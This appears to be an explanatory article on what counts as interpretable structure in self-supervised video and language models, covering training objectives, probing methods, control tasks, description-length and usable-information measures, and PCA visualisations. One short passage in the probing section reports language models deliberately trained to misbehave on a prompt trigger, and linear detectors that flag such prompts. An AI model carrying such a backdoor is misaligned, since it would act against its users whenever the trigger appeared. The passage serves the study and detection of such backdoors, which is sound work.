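# What Counts as Interpretable Internal Structure in Multimodal and Self-Supervised Predictive Models

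## Predictive models, their internal activations and the question

A self-supervised predictive model is a neural network that learns, without human labels, to predict a hidden or future part of its input, which can be text, sound, images or video. Large language models learn this way by predicting the next word of a text. So do video models such as V-JEPA 2, which Meta trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then adapted to plan the movements of a robot arm. Training improves the network's predictions by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Nobody specifies which properties of the world the network should encode, and it develops whatever intermediate quantities help it predict.

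Interpretability researchers look for structure in a model's internal activations. Some train small classifiers to predict a property from the activations, while others alter the activations as the network runs and check what changes. A typical finding is that a video model encodes the direction a ball is moving. Researchers disagree about when such a finding describes the model and when it only reflects the data or the method.

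### From video to activations

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input, or for one part of an input. V-JEPA 2 is a convenient example because *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) examines its activations layer by layer. The model divides a clip of 16 frames, each 224 by 224 pixels, into 1,568 space-time patches (also called tokens, tubelets or cubes), arranged in a 14 by 14 grid at each of eight time steps. Each patch covers 16 by 16 pixels over two frames, so it contains 1,536 colour values. In the Large version, a first step turns these into a list of 1,024 numbers, which is the patch's first activation.

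The lists then pass through a transformer, a stack of layers that all have the same design; the Large version has 24. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, describe the two steps inside each layer. The attention step updates every patch's list with information from the lists of other patches. The feed-forward step transforms each patch's list on its own. Skip connections run alongside both steps and add the result to what was there before. For a patch with list $h$, leaving out some rescaling, a layer does this:

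$$h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{Attention}(h, \text{all patches}), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{FeedForward}(h)$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After ten layers, it is the sum of the patch's first list and everything those layers have added. The design does not force any layer to erase its input. One clip produces about 1.6 million numbers per layer, or about 38 million in all, and none has an assigned meaning.

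### Training objectives

The loss, the quantity that training reduces, partly determines what a model's internal activations encode. A language model receives the text so far and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). If the actual next token is $x_t$, the loss is $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, which is zero only if the model gives that token a probability of one.

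*VideoMAE* (Tong, Song and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to fill in missing pixels instead. It drops 90 to 95% of a clip's patches, runs an encoder on the remainder and passes the result to a decoder, a smaller network that reconstructs the missing patches. The loss is the mean squared difference between the true and reconstructed pixels of those patches. Neighbouring frames look so alike that a network could copy the missing pixels from the frame before, so the mask covers the same positions in every frame, which is called tube masking. On a benchmark of actions that differ mainly in their motion, tube masking led to 69.6% accuracy after further training, compared with 61.5% when the mask removed whole frames.

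A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, also hides patches, but it predicts an encoding of the missing patches rather than their pixels. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) introduced the image version, I-JEPA, with a squared-error loss. Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to video in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, and Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) scaled it up in *V-JEPA 2*.

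V-JEPA 2 trains with three networks. An encoder $E$ processes the visible patches $x$. A predictor $P$ takes the result, together with mask tokens $\Delta$ that mark the positions of the hidden patches, and outputs a list of numbers for each hidden patch. A target encoder $\bar{E}$ processes the complete clip $y$ and supplies the answers. With $M$ for the set of hidden patches, the loss, in the form that Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA 2.1*, give, is

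$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{i \in M} \left\lVert P(E(x), \Delta)_i - \mathrm{sg}\big(\bar{E}(y)_i\big) \right\rVert_1$$

The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers. The stop-gradient, $\mathrm{sg}$, keeps training from adjusting the target encoder to shrink the loss; the target encoder's weights are a slow moving average of the weights of $E$. Without such a precaution, the encoder could reduce the loss to zero by outputting the same list for every video, which would make it useless. Bardes and colleagues give a partial argument for why the precaution works. The best possible predictor outputs the median of the target given the visible patches, and once the predictor is that good, the error shrinks further only if the encoder captures more about the clip. They hypothesize that the moving average keeps the predictor close to its best.

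Assran and colleagues train I-JEPA to predict encodings rather than pixels because they want the model to leave out details that no network could predict, such as the exact position of each blade of grass in a field. The choice of target greatly affects how well a simple classifier can label images from the model's activations. When the researchers used pixels as the target instead, the accuracy of a classifier trained on 1% of the labels in ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, fell from 66.9% to 40.7%.

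DINO (Caron et al.) trains a network by self-distillation. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same picture, and each outputs a probability distribution over a set of unnamed categories. The loss is the cross-entropy $-\sum_k P_{\text{teacher}}^{(k)} \log P_{\text{student}}^{(k)}$, which pulls the student's distribution towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's.

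*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) presented CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. It has one encoder for images and another for text. For a batch of $N$ pairs, training compares every image with every text, raising the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowering that of the other $N^2 - N$. CLIP used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step involved over a billion comparisons. The team had first tried training a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned too slowly.

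| Objective | Example | What the network receives | What it must match | Is the target a hidden part of the input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | GPT-3 | The text so far | The next token | Yes |
| Masked pixel reconstruction | VideoMAE | 5 to 10% of the patches | The pixels of the other patches | Yes |
| Prediction of encodings | I-JEPA, V-JEPA 2 | The visible patches | Encodings of the hidden patches | Yes, in encoded form |
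| Self-distillation | DINO | One crop of an image | The teacher's output for another crop | No |
| Image-text contrastive training | CLIP | A batch of images and texts | The true pairing | No |

Researchers use the word "predictive" in different ways. *From Alignment to Prediction* (Dutta, Vyas and Roy, 2026) reserves "predictive representation learning" for methods that predict the encoding of an unobserved part from an observed part, which excludes VideoMAE and language models. The survey *World Models* (2026) similarly describes JEPA as a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning. For a study of internal structure, it is more useful to call a model predictive if its loss makes it infer something missing from its input. This definition includes next-token predictors, VideoMAE and the JEPA models.

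DINO comes close, since the student often receives a small crop and has to match the teacher's output for a larger one. But the student receives no information about which region is missing, and it can do well by encoding only what the two crops have in common. CLIP matches a complete image with a complete text. It is also unclear whether CLIP counts as self-supervised, since Radford and colleagues note that earlier groups had described learning from paired images and text as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. Both models are still useful here as comparisons, and CLIP is the standard example of a network that handles two modalities.

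V-JEPA mainly learns to fill in missing parts of the frames rather than to forecast later ones, because the mask covers a region for the whole length of the clip. Bardes and colleagues also tried giving the encoder only the first part of the clip. With 6 of the 16 frames, accuracy on the motion benchmark was 49.8%, against 67.4% with the usual mask.

Small changes to the loss also matter. V-JEPA 2 computes its loss only on hidden patches. Mur-Labadia and colleagues added a term for the visible patches, which does not involve predicting anything hidden. A linear probe then became much better at labelling the regions of an image (its overlap with the correct regions rose from 22.2% to 33.8%), but accuracy on the motion benchmark fell from 72.8% to 62.5%. Further changes to the training recipe recovered most of the lost motion accuracy. A claim about what video models represent therefore needs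 to name the model and its loss.

### The missing decoder

A person can look at VideoMAE's reconstructed pixels or a language model's probabilities for the next word. V-JEPA 2 has no decoder, and its predictor outputs vectors trained only to resemble other vectors. If a ball rolls into the masked region, the model produces no picture of where it places the ball. *Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) calls this a necessary consequence of the architecture. The standard JEPA also makes a single prediction with no measure of uncertainty (*VJEPA*; Huang, 2026), so its output does not indicate whether the ball could have gone two ways.

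Researchers can train a decoder after they have trained the predictive model. Bardes and colleagues froze V-JEPA and trained a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise, to turn the predicted encodings into pixels without access to the visible part of the clip. Different random starts produced different pictures, and the researchers treated what stayed the same across them as the content of the prediction. In the same test on I-JEPA, a bird's back kept its correct pose across samples while the background and fine detail varied.

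That reasoning is sensible but not conclusive. A decoder trained on natural images has learned regularities of its own and could supply the same likely detail every time. Liu makes this objection to attached components in general, arguing that a language model on top of a frozen video encoder may produce a fluent, accurate description from its own knowledge of language, even when the encoder contributes little. Liu instead sorts the activations into a small set of discrete symbols without any labels. This avoids importing knowledge of language, though Liu grants that the sorting method has biases too.

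When VideoMAE reconstructs a ball in the right place, its built-in decoder shows what the model outputs, but not how the intermediate layers produced it. Researchers also usually discard the decoder after training and study the encoder alone, as Joseph and colleagues did with VideoMAE's successor. The evidence for internal structure therefore has to come from the activations, in models with or without a decoder.

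### A ball, a probe and four explanations

To study motion, Joseph and colleagues rendered 392 clips of a single ball rolling in a straight line across a floor, filmed from above, with eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions. They froze V-JEPA 2 and averaged the activations of all the patches at a given layer into one list of numbers. They then trained a linear probe, a small model that can only form weighted sums of its inputs, on that list. The probe recovered the ball's direction with an $R^2$ of 0.97, where 1 would be perfect. This result has at least four possible explanations.

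Perhaps the probe could read the ball's direction because it was already in the input. The pixels must contain the direction, and in a scene this plain it is easy to extract. If the ball stands out evenly from the floor and stays in view, a weighted sum of pixel brightness gives its position in any frame, and subtracting its first position from its last gives its direction, without a neural network. Averaging over patches blocks this shortcut because it discards where each patch was, but the team found fragments of direction in patches of the earliest layers, which a probe on the average could partly combine. To address this concern, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define a world model as an internal encoding of the state of whatever produced the data, and require a check that the encoding is not a trivial consequence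 of the data or the task.

Alternatively, a flexible enough probe could receive the ball's positions and calculate the direction itself. Bardes and colleagues showed how much a probe can contribute by reading action categories from the same frozen V-JEPA encoder in two ways. A classifier on the plain average of the patches scored 56.7%, while one that first learned which patches to weight and then passed them through a small network scored 73.7%. A linear probe can calculate much less on its own, but with 1,024 inputs and fewer than 400 clips it could still fit its training clips perfectly, so only its score on other clips counts.

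The activations may also carry the direction without anything later in the network depending on it, which would not change the probe's score. This can easily happen because the residual stream can carry information from layer to layer without any layer acting on it.

Finally, the model may use the direction to make its predictions. V-JEPA 2's training makes this plausible, because when a ball rolls into a masked region, the correct encodings for the hidden patches depend on where it was heading. But this only shows that the direction would be useful to compute. Evidence that the model uses it would require an intervention, a change to the activations while the model runs. If the model does use the direction, altering the encoded direction should change the predictions for the patches along the ball's path to match.

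These explanations can hold together, and the probe's score alone cannot separate them. Researchers have put forward seven criteria that go some way towards doing so. For the ball they amount to this:

- Information can be decoded if a probe reads the direction correctly from the activations of clips that played no part in its training.
- It carries much variance if the direction lies along the leading principal components, the orthogonal directions in which the activations vary most.
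- It can be described in words if a phrase such as "something moving left" correctly predicts when a neuron, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions), will be active.
- It has a definite shape if the activations for the eight directions form a recognisable figure, such as a circle with neighbouring directions side by side.
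- The model uses it if changing the encoded direction changes the model's predictions in the way that a real change of direction would.
- It is shared across modalities if the same encoding responds to a film of a ball rolling left and to a sentence about one.
- The model learned it if the finding disappears in a null baseline, such as the same network with random weights.

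## Information a probe can read out

Most claims that a network encodes some property begin with a probe. A researcher freezes the network, runs labelled inputs through it, stores the activations of one layer and trains a second, much smaller model to predict the labels from them. A linear probe for a property with several possible values computes

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations for one input, $W$ is a matrix with one row of weights per label, and $b$ adds a constant to each label's score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. If the property is a number, such as a speed, the probe leaves out the softmax and training reduces the squared error instead. The network's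 weights stay fixed. The training problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and two researchers with the same activations should reach the same loss.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used such probes to compare the layers of a network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with 16 blocks of layers, a probe after the first block chose the wrong ImageNet category 94% of the time. The error fell at almost every later block and was 31% after the last. Part of that drop may be due to the later probes having more inputs. Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the whole image, which gave the early probes 256 numbers and the late ones 2,048. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six blocks that all have 1,024 channels, so the extra inputs cannot explain the whole drop.

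The random layers of a small, untrained digit-recognition network cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. A layer can therefore make a property easier to read out without any training.

### Linear, multilayer and attentive probes

A multilayer probe puts one or more non-linear steps between the activations $h$ and the answer. With one hidden layer, it computes $\mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h))$, where $g$ sets negative numbers to zero. It can combine activations in ways that no weighted sum can, for example by responding only when exactly one of two numbers is large.

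In vision models there is a further choice, because each image or clip has many patches and each patch has its own list. The usual linear probe works on the average. Since a linear function of an average is the average of the linear function,

$$W\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} h_i\Big) + b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} (W h_i + b)$$

every patch gets an equal vote. If only five patches out of 1,568 contain the ball, the other 1,563 can swamp them. A researcher can instead apply the probe to each patch separately, which produces a map of where the property is readable. Such a map needs some care, because attention moves information between patches, and the direction of a ball may be readable at a patch where there is no ball.

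Attentive probes learn how much weight to give each patch. In the simplest version, the probe has a learned query vector $q$, gives each patch the weight $a_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i(q \cdot h_i)$, and passes the weighted sum $\sum_i a_i h_i$ to a linear classifier. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) uses a small two-layer network to compute the weights. The probe that came with V-JEPA is larger still, and *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) classes it as equivalent to a whole transformer block. With 1,024 numbers per patch, the four square matrices in its attention step alone have over four million parameters, compared with 8,200 in a linear probe for eight directions.

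The 17-point gap between the two readouts of V-JEPA described earlier has at least two possible explanations. *Video Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) repeats the hypothesis that nothing in V-JEPA's training pushes the encoder to make categories linearly separable. *Attention, Please!* offers a different explanation for models trained on masked patches. Their useful information is spread over the patches, whereas DINO trains a single summary token directly, so a probe on one summary vector understates what the masked models contain. The V-JEPA comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations because the larger probe both selects patches and adds non-linear steps. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) separates the effects of patch selection and non-linearity by testing linear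 probes on the patch average and on the summary token, an attentive probe with only a linear classifier on top, and a non-linear attentive probe.

### From "decodable" to "represented"

Written out in full, the argument from a successful probe to a claim about the model goes roughly like this:

1. A probe predicts the property accurately from the activations.
2. If so, the activations contain information about that property.
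3. If the activations contain information about a property, the network has encoded it.
4. If the network has encoded a property, it represents that property.
5. So the model represents the property.

A probe may predict a property accurately by reading something that correlates with it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. If all the fast balls in a set of clips rolled left, a probe for direction could succeed by reading speed. The 392 ball clips avoid this particular problem because they pair every direction with every speed and starting position.

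Activations can also contain information that the network did nothing to encode. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, one could work out the word from the ripples, but the ripples are only an effect of the letters hitting the water, and the pond does not represent the word.

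A network can also hold information that its task does not require. Belinkov's review of probing, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), describes an experiment he ran with Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy. They trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to read the property from the models' activations.

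I suspect the argument sounds convincing largely because of the word "represent".

Engineers often call any list of activations a representation. By that definition, the conclusion that a model represents what a probe reads out is true but adds nothing new. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, reserves the word for internal patterns that stand for something in the world. A probe cannot establish the more interesting conclusion that a model has representations of this kind. Evidence that later layers use the information would help, but getting it requires an intervention.

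### Fitting any labels at all

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 clips, with 1,024 activations for each, and labels every clip $+1$ or $-1$ by tossing a coin. A linear probe fits these labels perfectly if it satisfies one equation per clip:

$$w \cdot h_j + b = y_j, \qquad j = 1, \dots, 1000$$

Fitting a linear probe exactly to 1,000 labelled clips, with 1,024 activations per clip, means solving 1,000 equations in 1,025 unknowns (1,024 weights and a constant). Unless some clip's activations are a weighted combination of the others', the equations have infinitely many solutions for every choice of labels $y$. The probe can reproduce any of the $2^{1000}$ possible labellings, so 100% accuracy on the training clips is no evidence about the network. Alain and Bengio warned that measurements from a probe with too many inputs would be meaningless for this reason.

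Testing the probe on new clips solves this problem. A probe trained on labels assigned by coin toss will be right about half the time on clips it has not seen. With 200 new clips, luck typically moves the score by 3 or 4 percentage points, so even 65% accuracy would be good evidence of a real statistical relationship between the activations and the labels.

The test clips have to differ enough from the training clips. A random split of the ball clips would put the same starting position and direction in both halves, at slightly different speeds, so a probe could do well by matching each test clip to a similar training clip. Holding out entire starting positions is a harder test. Even then, a good score doesn't show whether the probe computed most of the answer itself, or how well it would have done from the raw pixels.

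### Control tasks and selectivity

The overlap problem is severe in text because the same words appear in the training and test sentences. A probe for parts of speech could memorise that "dog" is a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

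They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model, using 45 part-of-speech tags:

| Probe on ELMo's first contextual layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes perform equally well on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn nearly any assignment of tags to words. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, hardly reduced this ability. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units reduced it a lot, with almost no loss of accuracy.

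Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first contextual layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors. The second layer was barely ahead of the untrained network in accuracy, but it had the highest selectivity, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so the probe has to rely on something closer to part of speech. They also argue that a probe's result depends on both the probe and the representation.

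Control tasks rest on the assumption that only the probe can solve a random task, but the activations also help, because random tags are easy to learn when word identity is easy to read from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective of those tested, although other tests in the same work suggested the opposite. Control tasks also require random labels to be attached to something that recurs. Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to apply them to properties of whole sentences, and video has the same difficulty. If each of the 392 ball clips got its own random direction, no probe could predict the labels of new clips, and every probe would look selective. A useful control would have to assign random labels according to something that recurs across clips, such as the starting position.

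### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with description length, which also reflects the effort needed to reach that accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. The description length is the fewest bits she needs to send Bob the labels. If the activations are clearly related to the labels, a probe can predict most of the labels from them, so the message is short.

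In their online code, Alice sends a first block of $n_1$ labels without any help, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until the last block. The total is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{m=2}^{M} C_m, \qquad C_m = \sum_{j \in \text{block } m} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{m-1}(y_j \mid h_j)}$$

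where $M$ is the number of blocks, $C_m$ is the cost of block $m$ in bits, and $q_{m-1}(y_j \mid h_j)$ is the probability that a probe trained on all the earlier blocks gives to the correct label of input $j$. For 1,000 clips with eight directions, sending every label unaided costs 3,000 bits. If a probe trained on the first 100 clips gave the correct direction a probability of 0.99 on all the others, the total would be about 313 bits: 300 for the first 100 clips and 13 for the rest. Random directions would save nothing, even though a linear probe could fit every batch it trained on. Voita and Titov's other method, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly, so a complicated probe makes the message longer.

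They tried both codes on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's lowest layer, where a word's activations do not depend on its sentence, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). This makes sense because the random tag depends only on the word, while the real one sometimes depends on context. The variational code was still longer for the random tags (267 kilobits) than for the real ones (163 kilobits). Across ten probe set-ups on this layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but the description length was never shorter for them.

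Description length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. When Voita and Titov randomised ELMo's weights above the lowest layer, part-of-speech accuracy on the first contextual layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. Description length still depends on the kind of probe and the data set, and a short code does not show that the network uses the property.

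### The dispute over probe complexity

All these repairs treat a powerful probe as a danger. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued the opposite. If the aim is to find out how much information the activations $R$ contain about a property $T$, the natural measure is their mutual information, $I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$, the amount by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the property. A probe $q$ gives a lower bound on it:

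$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

where $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's cross-entropy. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so the researcher should use the best one available, however complex. Pimentel and colleagues saw no reason to penalise memorising either, since learning a language involves a good deal of it.

They then turned the same reasoning against probing itself. A network computes its activations from its input, and by the data-processing inequality no computation can add information about $T$. For a sentence $X$ and a network $f$,

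$$I(T; f(X)) \le I(T; X)$$

The activations of BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, are computed from sentences, so they cannot contain more information about grammar than the sentences do. They contain exactly as much if no two sentences produce identical activations, which is very likely because the activations are lists of hundreds of numbers. In that case, a perfect probe would measure how much information English sentences contain about their grammar, which is not a fact about BERT. The same limit applies to video, so no layer of V-JEPA 2 can contain more information about a ball's direction than the pixels do.

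Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information as fastText's, because one can recover the word from them. But for part of speech, the estimated information was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages, and in Basque the remaining uncertainty was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.29 with fastText. Although they trained 50 deep probes for each estimate and kept the best, they could not extract all the information from a limited amount of data. They concluded that future work should define and measure how easy information is to extract.

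For many researchers, ease was the point all along. Alain and Bengio had illustrated it with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as a page of hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would help someone standing near the lion. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, gave the idea a precise form. They first fix a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that an observer is able to use. The usable information that $X$ provides about $Y$ is the improvement in the best prediction from that set:

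$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The first term is the lowest expected loss without seeing $X$, and the second is the lowest with it. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the difference between them is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian error, the difference is $R^2$ multiplied by the variance of $Y$. The $R^2$ of 0.97 for the ball's direction therefore measures the information usable by an observer limited to weighted sums.

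Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through computation. An encrypted message and its plain text contain the same information about an enemy's plans, but decrypting the message makes the plans much easier to predict. A network can similarly make the information in pixels easier to use, as the falling error across ResNet-50's blocks shows.

This answers the objection but leaves the choice of $\mathcal{V}$ open. Linear predictors are popular partly because a later layer can read a linearly encoded property with a single matrix. But transformer layers also contain non-linear steps, so they may use information that a linear probe misses. Hewitt and Liang found signs of this in ELMo. On the task of finding which word another word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3%, while the simpler bilinear probe scored 89.0%. The hidden-layer probe also did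 slightly better on the random version of the task than on the real one, so it is unclear how much of its advantage came from ELMo.

How strong a probe to use depends on the question. A test of whether activations leak private information should use the strongest probe available, because an attacker would. Researchers studying how a layer organises information learn more from a simple probe, or from a range of probes with the effort reported for each.

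### What a careful claim includes

A probe's accuracy, such as the 87.8% Belinkov discussed in his review, has no meaning without comparisons. These might include always guessing the most common label, probing a randomised network, or training a separate model on the input to see how predictable the property is. Belinkov concluded that absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to defend, but that relative claims are reasonable, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another.

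Barez and colleagues take much the same position in their 2026 survey. They accept probes as evidence that information is present, as a way to compare layers, and as a source of hypotheses. They reject the inference that a model uses a property because a probe can read it out, or that the property is absent because a probe failed. They recommend that researchers report control tasks, use the least expressive probe that will do, show the trend across layers instead of only the best layer, and repeat the analysis with different random seeds and data splits.

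Decoding is enough for some purposes, such as warning of misbehaviour. The survey describes work on language models that other researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A linear detector separated triggered from normal prompts with an area under the ROC curve above 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A warning system has to work reliably on new inputs, but it does not need to show how the model produces the behaviour.

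A careful claim about the ball would specify the layer, the kind of probe and whether the probe used single patches or an average. It would include the $R^2$ on starting positions held out from the probe's training, along with the scores of the same probe on raw pixels and on a network with random weights. Those results might support the conclusion that direction is easier to read with a weighted sum from this layer than from the pixels.

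A probing result covers only the property the probe tests for. Belinkov counts this among the method's basic limits, because researchers tend to probe for what they already expect a model to need and for what existing data sets label. A video model could organise its activations mainly around something nobody has labelled, and a probe for direction of motion would not reveal it.

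## Principal components and the variance they capture

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of activations varies most. Researchers then look for something they recognise in those directions. Unlike a probe, PCA does not need labels. The method is about a century old, and *Principal component and clustering analysis on molecular dynamics data* credits it to the statisticians Pearson and Hotelling.

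Suppose a researcher has stored $n$ activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$, each a list of $d$ numbers, with average $\bar{h}$. The covariance matrix is

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (h_j - \bar{h})(h_j - \bar{h})^{\top}$$

Each diagonal entry is the variance of one of the $d$ numbers, and every other entry measures how far two of them rise and fall together. Along any direction $v$ of length one, the variance of the activations is $v^{\top} C v$. The first principal component is the direction that makes this as large as possible. As Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, explain, each later component captures as much of the remaining variance as it can while staying orthogonal to the earlier ones. These directions are the eigenvectors of $C$, the directions that $C$ stretches without turning:

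$$C v_k = \lambda_k v_k, \qquad \text{share of variance}_k = \frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance along $v_k$. An activation's score on component $k$ is the single number $v_k \cdot (h - \bar{h})$.

If $v_k$ is an eigenvector, so is $-v_k$, which makes the sign of a score arbitrary. The components also depend on the scale of each activation. Multiplying one of V-JEPA 2's 1,024 activations per patch by ten multiplies its variance by a hundred, which could make it the first component without adding any information.

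### Coloured maps of images and video

In vision research, PCA most often serves to turn a model's activations into a picture. The basic recipe is:

1. Run an image through the frozen model and take the list of activations for every patch. An image of 1,280 by 960 pixels with 16-pixel patches gives 80 by 60, or 4,800 lists.
2. Run PCA on these lists and keep each patch's scores on the first three components.
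3. Rescale each component's scores to the range 0 to 255, as *SINDER* (2024) describes.
4. Use the three scores as the amounts of red, green and blue, and put the patches back in their places.

In *DINOv2* (2023), which presents a successor to DINO, the researchers added an initial PCA and discarded every patch with a negative score on its first component, which removed the background. They then ran a second PCA on the remaining patches of three images of the same category, such as three birds, and coloured the result. Matching parts took the same colour in different images, even when the pose or style changed. The researchers inferred that the model had learned to tell objects from backgrounds and to divide objects into parts, although nobody had trained it to do either.

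Because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, PCA finds the division between object and background but does not identify which side is the object. *Neural Semantic Surface Maps* (2023), which uses DINOv2 to match points on three-dimensional shapes, takes the side that receives more of the model's attention to be the object.

The colours are also a choice, because three components have eight combinations of signs and six assignments to red, green and blue, giving 48 possible pictures. *DINOv3* (2025) tried them all and published the "visually most compelling one". Changing the colours can't create a boundary that is missing from the scores, but it can make an existing one much easier to see. The paper concluded from these pictures that DINOv3's activations were sharper, less noisy and more coherent than those of other models. Linear probes supported this conclusion. On a benchmark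 for labelling image regions, the overlap with the correct regions was 55.9% for DINOv3, 49.5% for DINOv2 and 42.7% for SigLIP 2, a model trained on images and text.

Mur-Labadia and colleagues used such maps to diagnose a weakness in V-JEPA 2. Its maps were noisy and showed only fragments of objects, and a linear probe on the same activations estimated depth poorly. The researchers suspected that the visible patches encoded little local detail because the loss excluded them. With the extra loss term described earlier, the heads of different dogs had the same colour, as did the wheels of different cars, and the depth error fell from 0.68 to 0.47.

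However, as the maps became cleaner, the model became worse at recognising objects. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 82.2% to 72.6%, alongside the drop in motion accuracy, until the team also applied the loss to intermediate layers. The maps seem to reflect how much local detail a model encodes in each patch, which is only one part of how well it performs.

Colours can be compared between images only if the same principal components are used for all of them. *DINO-Tok* (2025) ran PCA on different crops of one photograph that included a ruler. Channel 755 dominated whenever the ruler and enough of its surroundings were in view, but channel 616 dominated in a crop of an eye and channel 219 in a crop of a finger. *DINOv2* used shared components by running one PCA on three images together. *vividRGB* (2026), which works with DINOv3, estimates one set of components for each image and applies it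 to every altered version of that image.

Rescaling every component to the range from 0 to 255 also hides how much variance each one carries, so a component with 2% of the variance can look as vivid as one with 60%. Some of the variance reflects where a patch is rather than what it contains, so a smooth change of colour across an image may be partly a map of position. *Training-free Cross-domain Few-shot Segmentation via Robust Semantic Representation and Matching* (2026) measured the share of variance that comes from position-sensitive channels in each layer of DINOv3, and found that the small version's final output was less affected than the larger base version's.

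### High variance and importance

A map of the first three components is only a good summary if the directions with the most variance are also the important ones. A small example shows how badly this assumption can fail. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers,

$$h = (3a,\; 0.5b)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are independent and each is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The variances are 9 and 0.25, and the covariance between the two numbers is zero, so the principal components are simply the two axes. The share of $a$ is $9/9.25$, or 97.3%. A researcher who keeps only the first component loses $b$ completely, yet a linear probe can read both perfectly, since $a = h_1/3$ and $b = 2h_2$. A later layer of the network could do the same by giving $h_2$ a larger weight.

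With noise, the size of a signal does matter. If each number also contains Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a probe that uses the sign gets $b$ wrong about 16% of the time and $a$ almost never. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it gets $b$ wrong less than once in a million cases. So how well a probe can read a property depends on the property's variance relative to the noise variance in the same direction, and PCA only measures the sum of the two.

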